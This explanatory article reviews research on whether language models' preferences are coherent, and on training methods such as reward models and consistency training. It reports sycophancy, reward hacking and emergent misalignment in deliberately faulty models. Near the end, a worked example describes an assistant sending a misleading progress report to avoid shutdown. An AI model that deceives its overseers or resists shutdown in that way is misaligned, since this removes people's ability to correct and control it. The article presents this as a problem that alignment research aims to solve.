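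Even a small dip caused by noise makes a curve fail. Suppose a model's true chance of picking the train rises from 50% to 55% when the delay gets shorter. With 20 independent answers to each question, the observed rate would still drop about a third of the time. The researchers reduced this noise by using the setting that makes a model's answers vary least. But for the early version of GLM-4.5, they used the model's word probabilities instead of counting answers, so even a tiny dip could make a curve fail. This may explain much of the model's low score.

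A dip is not necessarily a cycle. If the rate falls from 90% to 85%, the language model still prefers both versions to the alternative. A cycle requires the rate to fall from above 50% to below it. The bell-curve model that Mazeika and colleagues used also allows some dips. Suppose the alternative has a mean of 0 and a spread of 1, one version has a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.5, and a better version has a mean of 1.1 and a spread of 1. The language model would pick the first version over the alternative 81% of the time and the better version only 78% of the time, because its choices about the better version are noisier.

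The pass rate also depends on the length of the curve. Each curve has six steps, so if dips were independent and occurred at 8% of steps, about 40% of curves would fail. The results therefore suggest that models usually respond in the right direction but often dip at least once on a curve.

Pass rates also differed by topic. Without reasoning, models passed 68% of the time on outcomes about lives and species, but only 40% on religion and 38% on personal freedom. Ajayi and colleagues argue that simple noise would have affected all topics equally, and that models may be reproducing real disagreements in their training text. Alternatively, models may choose saving lives over most alternatives in every version, which would produce flat curves that pass easily.

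### Choices that models have to act on

These choices are all hypothetical, but Wang and colleagues made their 20 models carry out whatever they chose. In one experiment, the models chose which of two questions to answer, from a set of 200 based mostly on real questions from Quora. In another, they chose between 180 work tasks from GDPval, which covers 44 occupations. The models named their choice on the first line and then started work. To save money, the researchers cut off work on the GDPval tasks after 300 tokens, but the models weren't told this before choosing.

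On the Quora questions, more capable models had fewer cycles (a correlation of −0.67). But some models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second. When the order is random, a model that always picks the first option is effectively choosing between tasks at random, so it will produce many cycles. Excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation on the Quora questions to −0.60. On the GDPval tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining models was −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

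Wang and colleagues consider the results with all the models more representative, because a cycle is incoherent whether it comes from position bias or from conflicting preferences. That is reasonable for predicting how a model will behave in use, but less helpful for finding out whether capable models have more orderly preferences about work, since a weak model could improve its score just by learning to ignore the order of the options. The filtered GDPval result covers only 13 models, which is too few to show whether there is a trend.

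Their experiments don't measure how far stated and revealed preferences differ, since the models faced different options from those in the hypothetical studies. But they cite a 2025 study by Shen, Clark and Mitra that found a substantial gap between the values models state and the actions they take, and one by Zhou and Ackerman (2026) that found that offering models outcomes they preferred did not reliably improve their work. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, and found that larger models more often named the option with the highest fitted utility, though these answers are still statements rather than actions.

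Models can also be wrong about the reasons for their choices. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had models choose between two drugs, two policies or two pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on each of four attributes, such as a drug's safety and effectiveness, and neither option was better on all four. After choosing, the model said which attribute had mattered most.

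The researchers then estimated how much weight each attribute carried in a model's choices. These weights correctly predicted 80.4% of its choices on new problems. But the attribute that the model named was the most influential one, according to the weights, only 61.0% of the time. For example, the travel assistant might say that it picked the train for its low emissions, while its other bookings suggest that price was decisive. Some of the mismatch may come from errors in the estimated weights. Still, a model's choices can be fairly orderly even when its explanations are unreliable, which is a reason to measure preferences from choices.

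### Dollar values that don't add up

A ranking can be free of cycles even when the strengths of the preferences behind it contradict each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested these strengths in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*. Each prompt described a customer's tastes and asked the model how many dollars flights, apartments or hotel rooms were worth to that customer.

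Language models answered two kinds of question about a customer's choice between trips. Suppose a flight costs $350 and a train $280. In the first kind, the model gives the most that the customer would pay for each trip. If it answers $400 for the flight and $300 for the train, the customer gains $50 from buying the flight and $20 from buying the train, so the train would have to be $30 cheaper to be equally attractive. In the second kind, the model directly states how much cheaper the train would have to be. If it answers $60, no single set of dollar values fits all of its answers.

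The researchers asked the model each question 15 times in separate conversations and averaged the answers to cancel out most random variation. They then found the dollar values that best fit all the averages. The first three columns of figures below show the typical remaining error as a share of the average price. The last two show how often the model's answers to the two kinds of question reliably differed, and how often they reliably favoured opposite options.

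| Model | Flights | Apartments | Hotels | Different answers | Opposite options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

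Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 still make inconsistent choices, although they are newer than the Claude and GPT models in the other studies. Their errors are small for flights and apartments but large for hotels. Qwen has the largest error for hotels but the fewest reliable differences, probably because its answers vary so much that real ones are harder to detect. The size of the error is therefore a better guide to how serious the inconsistency is than the number of reliable differences.

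Ford and colleagues also compared models' direct answers with the sum of smaller steps. If the train would have to be $30 cheaper to match the flight, and the coach $50 cheaper to match the train, the coach should have to be $80 cheaper to match the flight. The direct answer reliably differed from the sum in 6.2% to 68.8% of comparisons, depending on the model, though it seldom favoured the opposite option.

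These results concern a model's judgements about somebody else, so they don't show what the model itself prefers. They also depend on the assumption that an extra dollar matters equally whatever the customer has already spent, which may not be true of someone choosing an apartment on a tight budget. People answer such questions inconsistently too, but the researchers did not test any people, so the results can't show whether models are less consistent than people. Still, a company that uses a model to infer its customers' preferences could recommend a different hotel depending on which question it asked.

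### Changing the setting

Mazeika and colleagues found that their results held under translation, rephrasing and the addition of irrelevant text. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* instead varied the task, having five models choose between the same outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or without any setting.

The overall ranking of 50 outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two settings. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank by a statistically significant amount between at least one pair of settings. The list runs from curing Alzheimer's disease to nuclear war, so an outcome can move several places among its neighbours without disturbing the overall order.

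The ratios between utilities changed more. For a typical pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five settings was 2.47 times the smallest. If saving a life had four times the utility of receiving $1 million in one setting, it might have about ten times the utility in another. The researchers assigned "no change" a utility of zero. The ratios depend on that choice, and they vary widely when an outcome's utility is close to zero. When the researchers used only ratios to the $1 million outcome, the largest was typically 1.92 times the smallest.

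A model whose preferences depend on the setting may still be perfectly coherent within each setting, and it may be coherent overall if its preferences are partly about the setting itself.

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found that the order of presentation alone had large effects on models' moral choices. They gave five models pairs of short scenes that violated different moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty or sanctity, and asked which was worse. They used seven principles, six levels of severity and two orders of presentation, which made 60 sets of choices across the five models.

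In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's majority choices followed a single ranking of the principles. Coin tosses would produce such a ranking in only about one set in 400, so the choices were far from random. But the model followed a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair in only eight sets. Swapping the order of the scenes changed the ranking or the violations in it for 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity.

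The researchers also tested whether a mixture of several rankings could produce the choices. The model from earlier that treats three rankings of the trips as equally likely would pass, even though its majority choices form a cycle. Only 13 of the 60 sets passed, so switching between rankings doesn't explain most of the incoherence.

Averaging can hide inconsistency in a model's choices. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's choices over all severities and both orders, four of the five models had a consistent ranking. For three of these, the ranking matched none of the model's individual sets of choices. For example, suppose that with the options in one order, a model picks A over B 80% of the time, B over C 80% of the time and C over A 60% of the time, which is a cycle. In the other order it gives the same answers, except that it picks A over C 90% of the time. On average it picks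 A over C 65% of the time, so the cycle disappears. Mazeika and colleagues also average over the two orders. Their low cycle rates therefore describe a model's average tendencies, while a user who asks a question once gets the model's answer to only one order of the options.

### Testing the axioms one at a time

*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* tested axioms of rational choice directly by having twelve models choose between investments described by their expected return and risk. The choices were almost perfectly transitive and changed smoothly as the returns and risks changed. The models also rejected investments that had both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative. This was a fairly easy test of transitivity, because any fixed tradeoff between return and risk produces a consistent ranking.

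The models did worse when the menu changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Moving an investment to a different place in the list could change how much a model valued it. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse could change how strongly the model preferred one of the original two. These shifts changed the model's choice only when it was close to indifferent. The second problem violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, which concerns what else is on the menu. The paper calls this "independence", but it is different from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom of that name. The paper's test of "completeness" checks only that the model picks something from the menu, so a model with preferential gaps could pass it.

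In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested language models against the standard axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. Models that reasoned before answering obeyed the axioms more often than models that didn't. In a closer study of one small model, Qwen3-4B, reasoning led it to choose between gambles and certain payments almost entirely by expected winnings.

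That model was not consistent in everything. It strongly preferred a gamble with a known 50% chance of winning to one with unknown odds. This preference alone is compatible with maximizing expected utility, since the model might think the unknown gamble is less likely to win. But if it still preferred the known odds after the unknown gamble's winning and losing outcomes were swapped, no single probability could explain both choices, and the model would violate Savage's axioms.

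### Why the studies disagree

Each study changes something different between questions and has its own definition of a failure:

| Study | What changes between questions | What counts as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | which outcomes the model compares | a cycle among three outcomes, or a wrong prediction |
| Ajayi and colleagues | the quality of one outcome | any dip in a seven-point curve |
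| Wang and colleagues | which tasks the model compares | a cycle among three tasks |
| Ford and colleagues | the kind of question | dollar amounts that don't fit together |
| *LLMs Contain Multitudes* | the job the model is doing | a change in rank or in the ratio of two utilities |
| Wasson and colleagues | severity and order | any cycle among seven moral principles |

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies count cycles. Seven principles contain 35 sets of three. If 2.5% of those sets formed a cycle, as GPT-4o's result suggests, a group of seven principles would contain nearly one cycle on average. Many groups would then fail the test that Wasson and colleagues used, even though a model with the same cycle rate looks highly coherent by Mazeika and colleagues' measure.

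The rest arises because models are more coherent in some ways than in others. They are fairly good at ranking outcomes that differ a lot, as long as the setting stays the same and the researchers average over the order of the options. They are worse at ranking outcomes that differ only a little and at keeping the strength of a preference constant. A utility function that predicts 92% of choices between two outcomes may therefore be a poor guide to how much of one a model would give up for the other. Expected utility theory requires both consistent rankings and consistent strengths of preference.

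### Size and reasoning

The evidence that coherence grows with capability comes mostly from comparing weak models with strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues included models with as few as half a billion parameters, which often don't answer in any orderly way. Wang and colleagues found a weaker trend after excluding models with strong position bias. Among capable models, size doesn't seem to help reliably. Ajayi and colleagues compared three sizes of GPT-5.4, and the middle one, Mini, was the most coherent, whether or not the models reasoned first. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller and older model, scored 60.0% without reasoning, slightly more than the full GPT-5.4 scored with reasoning. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, the most capable model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, changed its preferences the most between settings, and Llama 3.1 8B changed them the least.

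Ajayi and colleagues conjecture that distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, may make the small model more coherent than the large one. If so, the effect of size on coherence would be hard to study, since a small model's coherence might come partly from the larger model.

Reasoning has a clearer effect, but with exceptions. These are the shares of curves that passed their main test:

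| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Some of these gains may come from flatter curves. In all three sizes of GPT-5.4, reasoning reduced the share of curves with a reliable trend, for example from 82.3% to 70.0% in Mini. But reasoning also made the curves keep more closely to a single direction, so flatness probably doesn't explain all of the gains. For the full GPT-5.4, reasoning raised the pass rate from 56% to 90% on lives and species, but only from 7% to 10% on religion.

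This pattern makes sense if reasoning helps most where a model can find a rule and apply it. A model can compare lives saved or expected winnings the same way every time. The reasoning models that Tak and colleagues found to follow expected winnings may have been doing a calculation rather than acting on a stable preference. No similar calculation settles how much religious freedom is worth. Reasoning also doesn't stop the setting from affecting the answer. The models in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before each choice, and the setting changed both the reasoning and the choice.

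## How architecture and training can make preferences more coherent

Letting a language model reason before it answers often makes its choices more coherent without changing the model. Designers can also change how a system scores its options, the reward it learns from, or what its later training penalises.

### One score for every option

The most direct method is to give the system a function that assigns each option a number, and a rule that picks the option with the highest number. Its choices are then complete and transitive, and designers call such a system coherent by construction.

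Giving every booking a single score isn't enough to satisfy the other two axioms. For example, an assistant that scores each booking by its worst possible outcome violates independence. To satisfy all four axioms, the score of a lottery has to be the average of its outcomes' utilities, or rank lotteries in the same order as that average. A neural network that scores lotteries directly, without calculating the average, may or may not meet this condition.

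Even the right formula helps only if the system can apply it. Suppose there are 2,000 ways to combine flights, trains and connections between London and Edinburgh, and the travel assistant has time to score 200 of them. Choosing between just one flight and one train, it books the flight. Given the full list, it runs out of time before scoring that flight and books the train instead, so no single ranking fits both choices.

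If the assistant always overestimates how punctual trains are, it ranks trains too high, but its choices are still consistent with each other. Its choices become inconsistent when its estimate depends on how a question is worded. For example, if it gives a train a 20% chance of being late in answer to one question and a 70% chance of being on time in answer to another, it has two different scores for the same ticket.

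A coherent system can also do badly because it searches widely. Suppose 20 trips each have a true utility of 0.5, and the assistant's estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 0.69 on average, so the assistant will usually choose one of these trips over another with a known utility of 0.6. If the errors stay fixed, its choices follow a stable ranking, but the customer gets a worse trip.

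Some designs choose partly at random. In a rule called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to e raised to the power of β times its expected utility. With two options this becomes:

P(a over b) = σ( β × (EU(a) − EU(b)) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when z is 0. Researchers mostly use the rule to model imperfect human choices, but it works equally well for designing how an assistant chooses. With utilities of 1 for the flight and 0.7 for the train, the assistant picks the flight 57% of the time if β is 1 and 95% of the time if β is 10. Raising β makes its choices more repeatable without changing how it ranks the options.

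A designer can add a table of utilities to a language model, which has none of its own. The model assigns each trip a utility once, and ordinary software stores the numbers and makes all the comparisons. Choices among the stored trips are then coherent, even if the model would have contradicted itself. The drawback is that the table preserves the answers the model gave on one occasion, and a differently worded question might have produced a different table.

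### When rewards can express a preference

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect a higher total reward, a number it receives after each step. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed in 2004 that every goal amounts to maximising the expected total of such a reward. *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) calls this the reward hypothesis and assumes it is true. If it is, a designer with coherent preferences over histories, meaning complete sequences of steps, can always turn those preferences into rewards.

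*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) takes up the question of when it holds. If preferences over lotteries of histories satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility u. For u to be a sum of rewards, each step must also add the same amount whatever comes after it. In terms of preferences, for any step t and any two continuations A and B, the agent has to be indifferent between two coin tosses:

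½(t then A) + ½B ~ ½(t then B) + ½A

Replacing each side with its expected utility and rearranging gives:

u(t then A) − u(A) = u(t then B) − u(B)

So putting t first raises the utility of A and B by the same amount, which is the reward for t. Applying the same argument to each later step shows that the utility of the whole history is a sum of rewards. Many systems discount later rewards by a factor γ at each step. For these systems, the coin is biased, with probabilities of 1/(1 + γ) and γ/(1 + γ) instead of 1/2 each, and the utility of "t then A" is the reward for t plus γ times the utility of A.

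Perfectly coherent preferences can fail this condition. Suppose a customer wants to travel both ways by train or both ways by plane. Each of these trips has a utility of 1, and a trip that mixes the two has a utility of 0. She satisfies all four axioms if she values lotteries by their average utility. But no rewards for single bookings can match her preferences. Together, the two matching trips contain the same four bookings as the two mixed trips: an outward train, a return train, an outward flight and a return flight. The rewards for each pair of trips must therefore have the same total, but her utilities add up to 2 for the matching trips and 0 for the mixed ones.

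*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks like this one cannot be expressed by any reward that depends only on the current situation and action. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that check whether such a reward can express a task and, if so, construct one. In the customer's case, the designer can simply let the reward for the return booking depend on the outward booking.

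### Why the trained agent may want something else

An agent trained on a coherent reward may not come to prefer what that reward favours. Training evaluates behaviour only in the situations that come up, so two agents with different preferences receive the same reward if they act alike in those situations.

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) used this gap to create faulty models to study. They trained language models on conversations in which a user suggests the greatest common divisor of two numbers and asks whether it is right. In the training examples, the user was always right and the model always agreed, so "confirm correct answers" and "confirm whatever the user says" both fit every example. When users were wrong in later tests, the models that Africa and Mani went on to study systematically confirmed the wrong answers. The models learned by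 imitating examples, not from rewards, but rewarding each correct reply would leave the same ambiguity.

AI safety researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. They typically describe it as a mismatch between the utility function a system has learned and the one people intended, as Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) note in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. That description assumes that the system has a utility function. Training might instead produce a set of habits that each earned reward in their own setting but conflict when two settings overlap. A travel assistant could learn to favour cheap trips for students and fast trips for executives, and then answer erratically when an executive's daughter, who is a student, books a trip.

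### Reward models and circular feedback

Developers of language models usually train their reward models on people's comparisons of pairs of answers. The standard version, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each answer a single reward r:

P(a over b) = σ( r(a) − r(b) )

This is the two-option Boltzmann formula again, with rewards in place of utilities and β set to 1. Because each answer gets a single reward, the preferences cannot form a cycle.

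People's comparisons can be circular all the same. Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two times in three, and that people compared each pair equally often. The best-fitting rewards make each answer's predicted number of wins match its actual number. A wins two thirds of its comparisons with B and one third of those with C, which averages to one half. The same is true of B and C. The best fit therefore gives all three the same reward, and the model predicts:

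P(A over B) = P(B over C) = P(C over A) = σ(0) = ½

Each prediction should have been two thirds. The reward model is transitive only because it has discarded the pattern in the feedback.

The fit becomes more misleading when people compare some pairs more often than others. If they compare A with B four times as often as either of the other pairs, and the win rates stay the same, the best fit ranks A first, C second and B last. It predicts that A beats C 56% of the time, although C wins two thirds of those comparisons. People's preferences are the same as before, so the ranking comes from how often they compared each pair. An assistant trained on these rewards would learn to favour A.

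### Methods that keep the cycle

Several methods published in 2026 keep the cycles instead. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines an ordinary reward with a second component that can represent cycles. In its simplest form, the second component places each answer on a circle and gives it an advantage over any answer less than half a turn behind it. With A, B and C a third of a turn apart, A is ahead of B, B is ahead of C, and C is ahead of A. If the advantage is 0.8 times the sine of the angle between two answers, each advantage is 0.8 × 0.87, or about 0.69. Since σ(0.69) is about two thirds, the model reproduces the feedback.

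The circle alone cannot represent a fourth answer, D, that is better than all the others. D would have to be less than half a turn ahead of A, B and C at once, which is impossible because they are spread evenly around the circle. Huang and colleagues prove that extra dimensions solve this for some cycles, but that any fixed number of dimensions fails for some other cycle. Their combined model instead gives D a high ordinary reward. On RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, the combined model did better than either of its components alone, though only by 1.23% for the small model Gemma-2B-it.

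When the feedback is circular, no answer is best, because each one loses to another. Huang and colleagues therefore treat training as a game and look for a way of answering that no rival beats more than half the time. In the example, the solution is to give each of A, B and C a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, this mixture wins half the time when it answers A, one third of the time when it answers B and two thirds of the time when it answers C, which averages to one half. An assistant that always answered A would lose two times in three to one that always answered C.

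Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, trace circular feedback to two sources. A judge may be inconsistent about a single criterion, or a single verdict may combine several criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. Using language models as judges, they found that asking about each criterion separately reduced cycles without eliminating them. Their algorithm, PROSPER, repeatedly finds the criterion on which the model does worst against rivals similar to a reference model, and trains the model to improve on that criterion. PROSPER beat the other methods they tried on tests of instruction following and general chat, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters.

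Those tests measure how good the answers are, not whether the trained model has coherent preferences of its own. A model that learns to mix A, B and C will give different answers to the same question. A developer who wants to represent the feedback faithfully would therefore choose a different method from one who wants a stable ranking.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Ordinary training scores each answer separately, so it never directly penalises a contradiction between two answers. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose scoring groups of related answers together. Their consistency function φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they don't, and training maximises:

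ordinary score + λ × average of φ

The number λ sets how much consistency counts. For a travel assistant, φ could be −1 whenever its answers to three questions comparing the flight, the train and the coach form a cycle. Consistency sometimes requires a different reply. If the assistant chooses the train when it is option A, it has to answer "B" when the train moves to option B.

Pres and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's descriptions of itself. If the travel assistant describes itself as choosing by emissions but chooses by price, a designer can remove the contradiction by training it to describe its choices correctly, or by training it to choose by emissions, which would also change the trips it books.

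Designers still have to decide which differences between questions are irrelevant. The assistant's answer should depend on a customer's budget but not on her guess about the train's departure time. Pres and colleagues accept that too much consistency could make models rigid in tasks where context matters, and they don't argue for perfectly consistent models.

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) tested two methods for reducing these problems on five of Google's models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sycophancy means agreeing with a user who is wrong, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to fulfill a request it would normally refuse. Both methods start with a clean prompt, which contains only a question or request, and a wrapped version that adds a misleading cue, such as "I like answer A".

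The first method, bias-augmented consistency training, works on the model's words. The model answers the clean prompt, and the researchers then train it to give that same answer to the wrapped prompt. The second, activation consistency training, works on the numbers that pass between the model's layers as it reads a prompt. It penalises the average squared difference between those numbers for the two prompts:

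loss = average of ( activations on wrapped prompt − activations on clean prompt )²

Training on every part of the prompt made the second method unstable, so the researchers applied it only to the text that both prompts share at the end.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations would reduce sycophancy. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small model, on wrapped prompts and replaced its activations with those from the clean prompts. This raised the rate at which it avoided sycophancy from 49% to 86%. Replacing the activations in a single layer raised the rate to only 65%.

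Both training methods reduced sycophancy about equally well, and the first was better at stopping jailbreaks. Neither reduced the models' general knowledge. In two of the larger models, scores on the MMLU exam rose by about two standard errors under the first method. Training on answers from an older model generally gave worse results, which supports training a model on its own answers. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) extends the approach to two other parts of a model's internal processing, including the attention weights, which determine how much each word affects how the model processes the others.

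### When consistency training entrenches a fault

Consistency training can only copy what the model does on the clean prompt, so the result depends on the model's behaviour before training. Africa and Mani tested this with models that they had deliberately given one of four faults:

- Reward hacking exploits loopholes in how someone scores a task.
- Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that follows training on narrow bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
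- A spurious correlation is reliance on an irrelevant feature that happened to predict the right answer in training.
- Sycophancy came from the training on greatest common divisors.

They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, including the two that Irpan and colleagues used. For those two, the average changes in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points, were:

| Fault | Matching words | Matching activations |
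|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Spurious correlation | −13.2 | +9.5 |
| Sycophancy | +10.0 | +18.8 |

Each figure is an average of 20 runs. Matching activations reduced sycophancy in only two runs, but matching words reduced it in seven, so the average rise from matching words could be due to chance.

Africa and Mani's results for sycophancy seem to contradict those of Irpan and colleagues, but the two studies started with different models. Irpan and colleagues used ordinary models, which seldom agree with a wrong answer on a clean prompt. Africa and Mani used models that were already sycophantic, often even on clean prompts. They also found that, across methods, consistency training raised sycophancy by an average of 19.8 points in the base version of Llama 3.1 8B but hardly changed it in the version already trained to be a helpful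 assistant.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training strengthens whichever behaviour is most stable. Sycophantic replies followed a rigid pattern of agreement and praise, while reward hacking took many forms, such as guessing the test cases or repeating a question to inflate a count. But selecting consistent answers doesn't account for all of the fall in reward hacking. It still fell by 7.1 points when they trained models on their own most likely answers without selecting for consistency, while sycophancy barely changed. Retraining a model on its own ordinary answers may be enough to weaken an unstable fault such as reward hacking, whereas selecting or revising the answers seems to be what strengthens sycophancy.

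Consistency training also had a side effect outside the four faults. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. The models had artificial faults, so the effect may be a different size in commercial models, but it is still a good reason to repeat safety tests after consistency training.

### Replacing a model's utilities

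To change a model's preferences directly, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizen assembly, a representative group of people who deliberate on public questions. They drew citizen profiles from US census data, had a language model play each citizen, and recorded what share of the assembly preferred each outcome in a pair. They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to choose between the outcomes in the same proportions.

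On test questions, the model's agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. The researchers also saw less political bias when they plotted the model's policy preferences beside those of simulated politicians. The assembly was entirely simulated, though, so the model moved towards a language model's estimate of what Americans think.

The rise in agreement shows that the content of the model's preferences changed, but the model may not have become more coherent. Majority votes can form cycles, as they can on company boards, so a model that copied the assembly perfectly would copy any cycle too. The model was also trained to match how the assembly's votes were split, rather than to always pick the majority's choice. If 60% of the assembly prefers one outcome, a perfectly trained model picks it 60% of the time. If asked the same question twice, it would contradict itself 48%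 of the time (2 × 0.6 × 0.4).

After the fine-tuning, 30.0% of the model's answers to open questions matched the option with the highest fitted utility, down from 36.6%. Mazeika and colleagues regard the behaviour as mostly preserved, but the rate fell by almost a fifth, so the new preferences may guide the model's other answers somewhat less than the old ones did.

Some changes to a model's values may not require fine-tuning. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that some values shift with the prompt or with reasoning, while others change only when developers adjust the model's parameters. They recommend finding out which values are of which type and using the smallest intervention that works.

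### Three rankings with the same loss

A training loss can be perfect at detecting incoherence and still give no guidance about what to prefer. To see this, measure the strength of a preference by its log-odds:

s(X, Y) = ln( P(X over Y) / P(Y over X) )

In the Bradley–Terry model this equals r(X) − r(Y), so the strengths around any loop of three options add up to zero. A designer could therefore penalise a model by the square of that sum. Here are four travel assistants choosing between the flight (A), the train (B) and the coach (C):

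| Assistant | s(A, B) | s(B, C) | s(C, A) | Sum | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranks the trips as the customer does | 1 | 2 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ranks them in reverse | −1 | −2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Is always indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has circular preferences | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2.08 | 4.32 |

The loss penalises only the circular assistant. It is zero for an assistant that follows the customer's own ranking, one that always gives her the worst trip, and one that has no preference among the trips. Adding a penalty for answers that depend on the order of the options wouldn't separate these three, because all of them could give the same answers in any order. A loss that treats all outcomes alike and compares a model's answers only with one another can't favour a ranking over its reverse.

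Pres and colleagues warn that a model could satisfy a consistency measure by becoming so cautious that it never contradicts itself, and they recommend combining consistency with an ordinary training objective. Suppose customer feedback trains the assistant to prefer the flight to the train with strength 1 and the train to the coach with strength 2. The consistency loss then pushes it to prefer the flight to the coach with strength 3, even though no customer has compared those two. This greatly reduces the feedback needed when the original answers are right. If the preference for the flight over the train came from an airline's commission instead, the loss would spread that bias to its preference between the flight and the coach.

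Repeating an answer also doesn't show that it is correct. Zhang, Chen and colleagues asked models several times to predict the emoji for a tweet. The share of repeated answers exceeded the share of correct ones by 39 percentage points for GPT-4o and 53 for DeepSeek-V3. Training these models only to repeat their answers would widen the gap.

### How far designers can raise coherence

Designers can already make a system fully coherent when it has a modest number of options and can calculate its probabilities. For example, a booking program with a table of utilities meets all four axioms over the trips in the table. With larger problems, designers have to accept whatever incoherence comes from incomplete search or conflicting estimates.

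For language models, the evidence supports the narrower claim that developers can make a model less sensitive to a particular cue if they can identify the cue and generate prompts with and without it. *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) describes this method, called consistency training, as increasingly common. But Irpan and colleagues measured sycophancy and jailbreaks, and Africa and Mani measured specific faults and general ability. Neither group tested whether consistency training reduces preference cycles or makes a model value a lottery at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values, so it may have little effect on coherence in the full sense.

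Ajayi and colleagues suggest using their test as a training reward. A model that doesn't respond to improvements can pass the test with flat curves, so a designer would also have to reward the model for responding to them. The designer would then have to check the model on outcomes, settings and lotteries not used in training, because only gains there would show that its preferences had become more coherent and that it hadn't just learned the test.

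## Training agents to lack some preferences on purpose

Some researchers want AI systems to be less than fully coherent. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have no preference about when people shut them down. Such agents would violate completeness only when comparing different shutdown times.

### Why a preference about shutdown causes trouble

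Suppose the travel assistant is working through a queue of bookings, and its owner may shut it down at noon instead of in the evening. The assistant gives running until evening a utility of 10 and stopping at noon a utility of 4. It thinks there is a 50% chance that the owner will stop it at noon. It could lower that chance to 10% by sending a misleading progress report, which would take time worth 1 unit of utility:

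EU(no report) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.0

EU(misleading report) = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4

An assistant that maximises expected utility sends the report. If the utilities were reversed, it would have a reason to get itself shut down, perhaps by misbehaving on purpose.

Thornley proved a general version of this in 2024, and *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) sets it out. An agent can leave a shutdown button alone, or make someone more or less likely to press it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are transitive, that it reasons backwards from its later choices, and that it doesn't object to manipulating the button as such. Such an agent reliably tries to prevent the press if it prefers the outcome of staying on, and to cause the press if it prefers the outcome of being shut down.

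An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference between two options only by being exactly indifferent, and a small improvement to one of them, such as one extra good booking in the evening, would break the tie. Under an older proposal, designers would keep restoring the tie by adding a correction to the agent's utility function. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that the corrected agent would act as if shutdown were impossible, so it would have no reason to keep its off switch working. A preferential gap needs no correction, because the agent still lacks a preference after either option improves slightly.

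### Two short histories and two long ones

Thornley calls his condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is a history, and its length is the time until shutdown. An agent satisfies POST if it has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose the assistant could bring about four histories. In s1 and s2 it runs until noon, and in l1 and l2 it runs until evening. The customer gets the right ticket in s1 and l1 and the wrong one in s2 and l2. These are all the possible comparisons:

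| Histories | Lengths | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| s1 and s2 | both short | s1 |
| l1 and l2 | both long | l1 |
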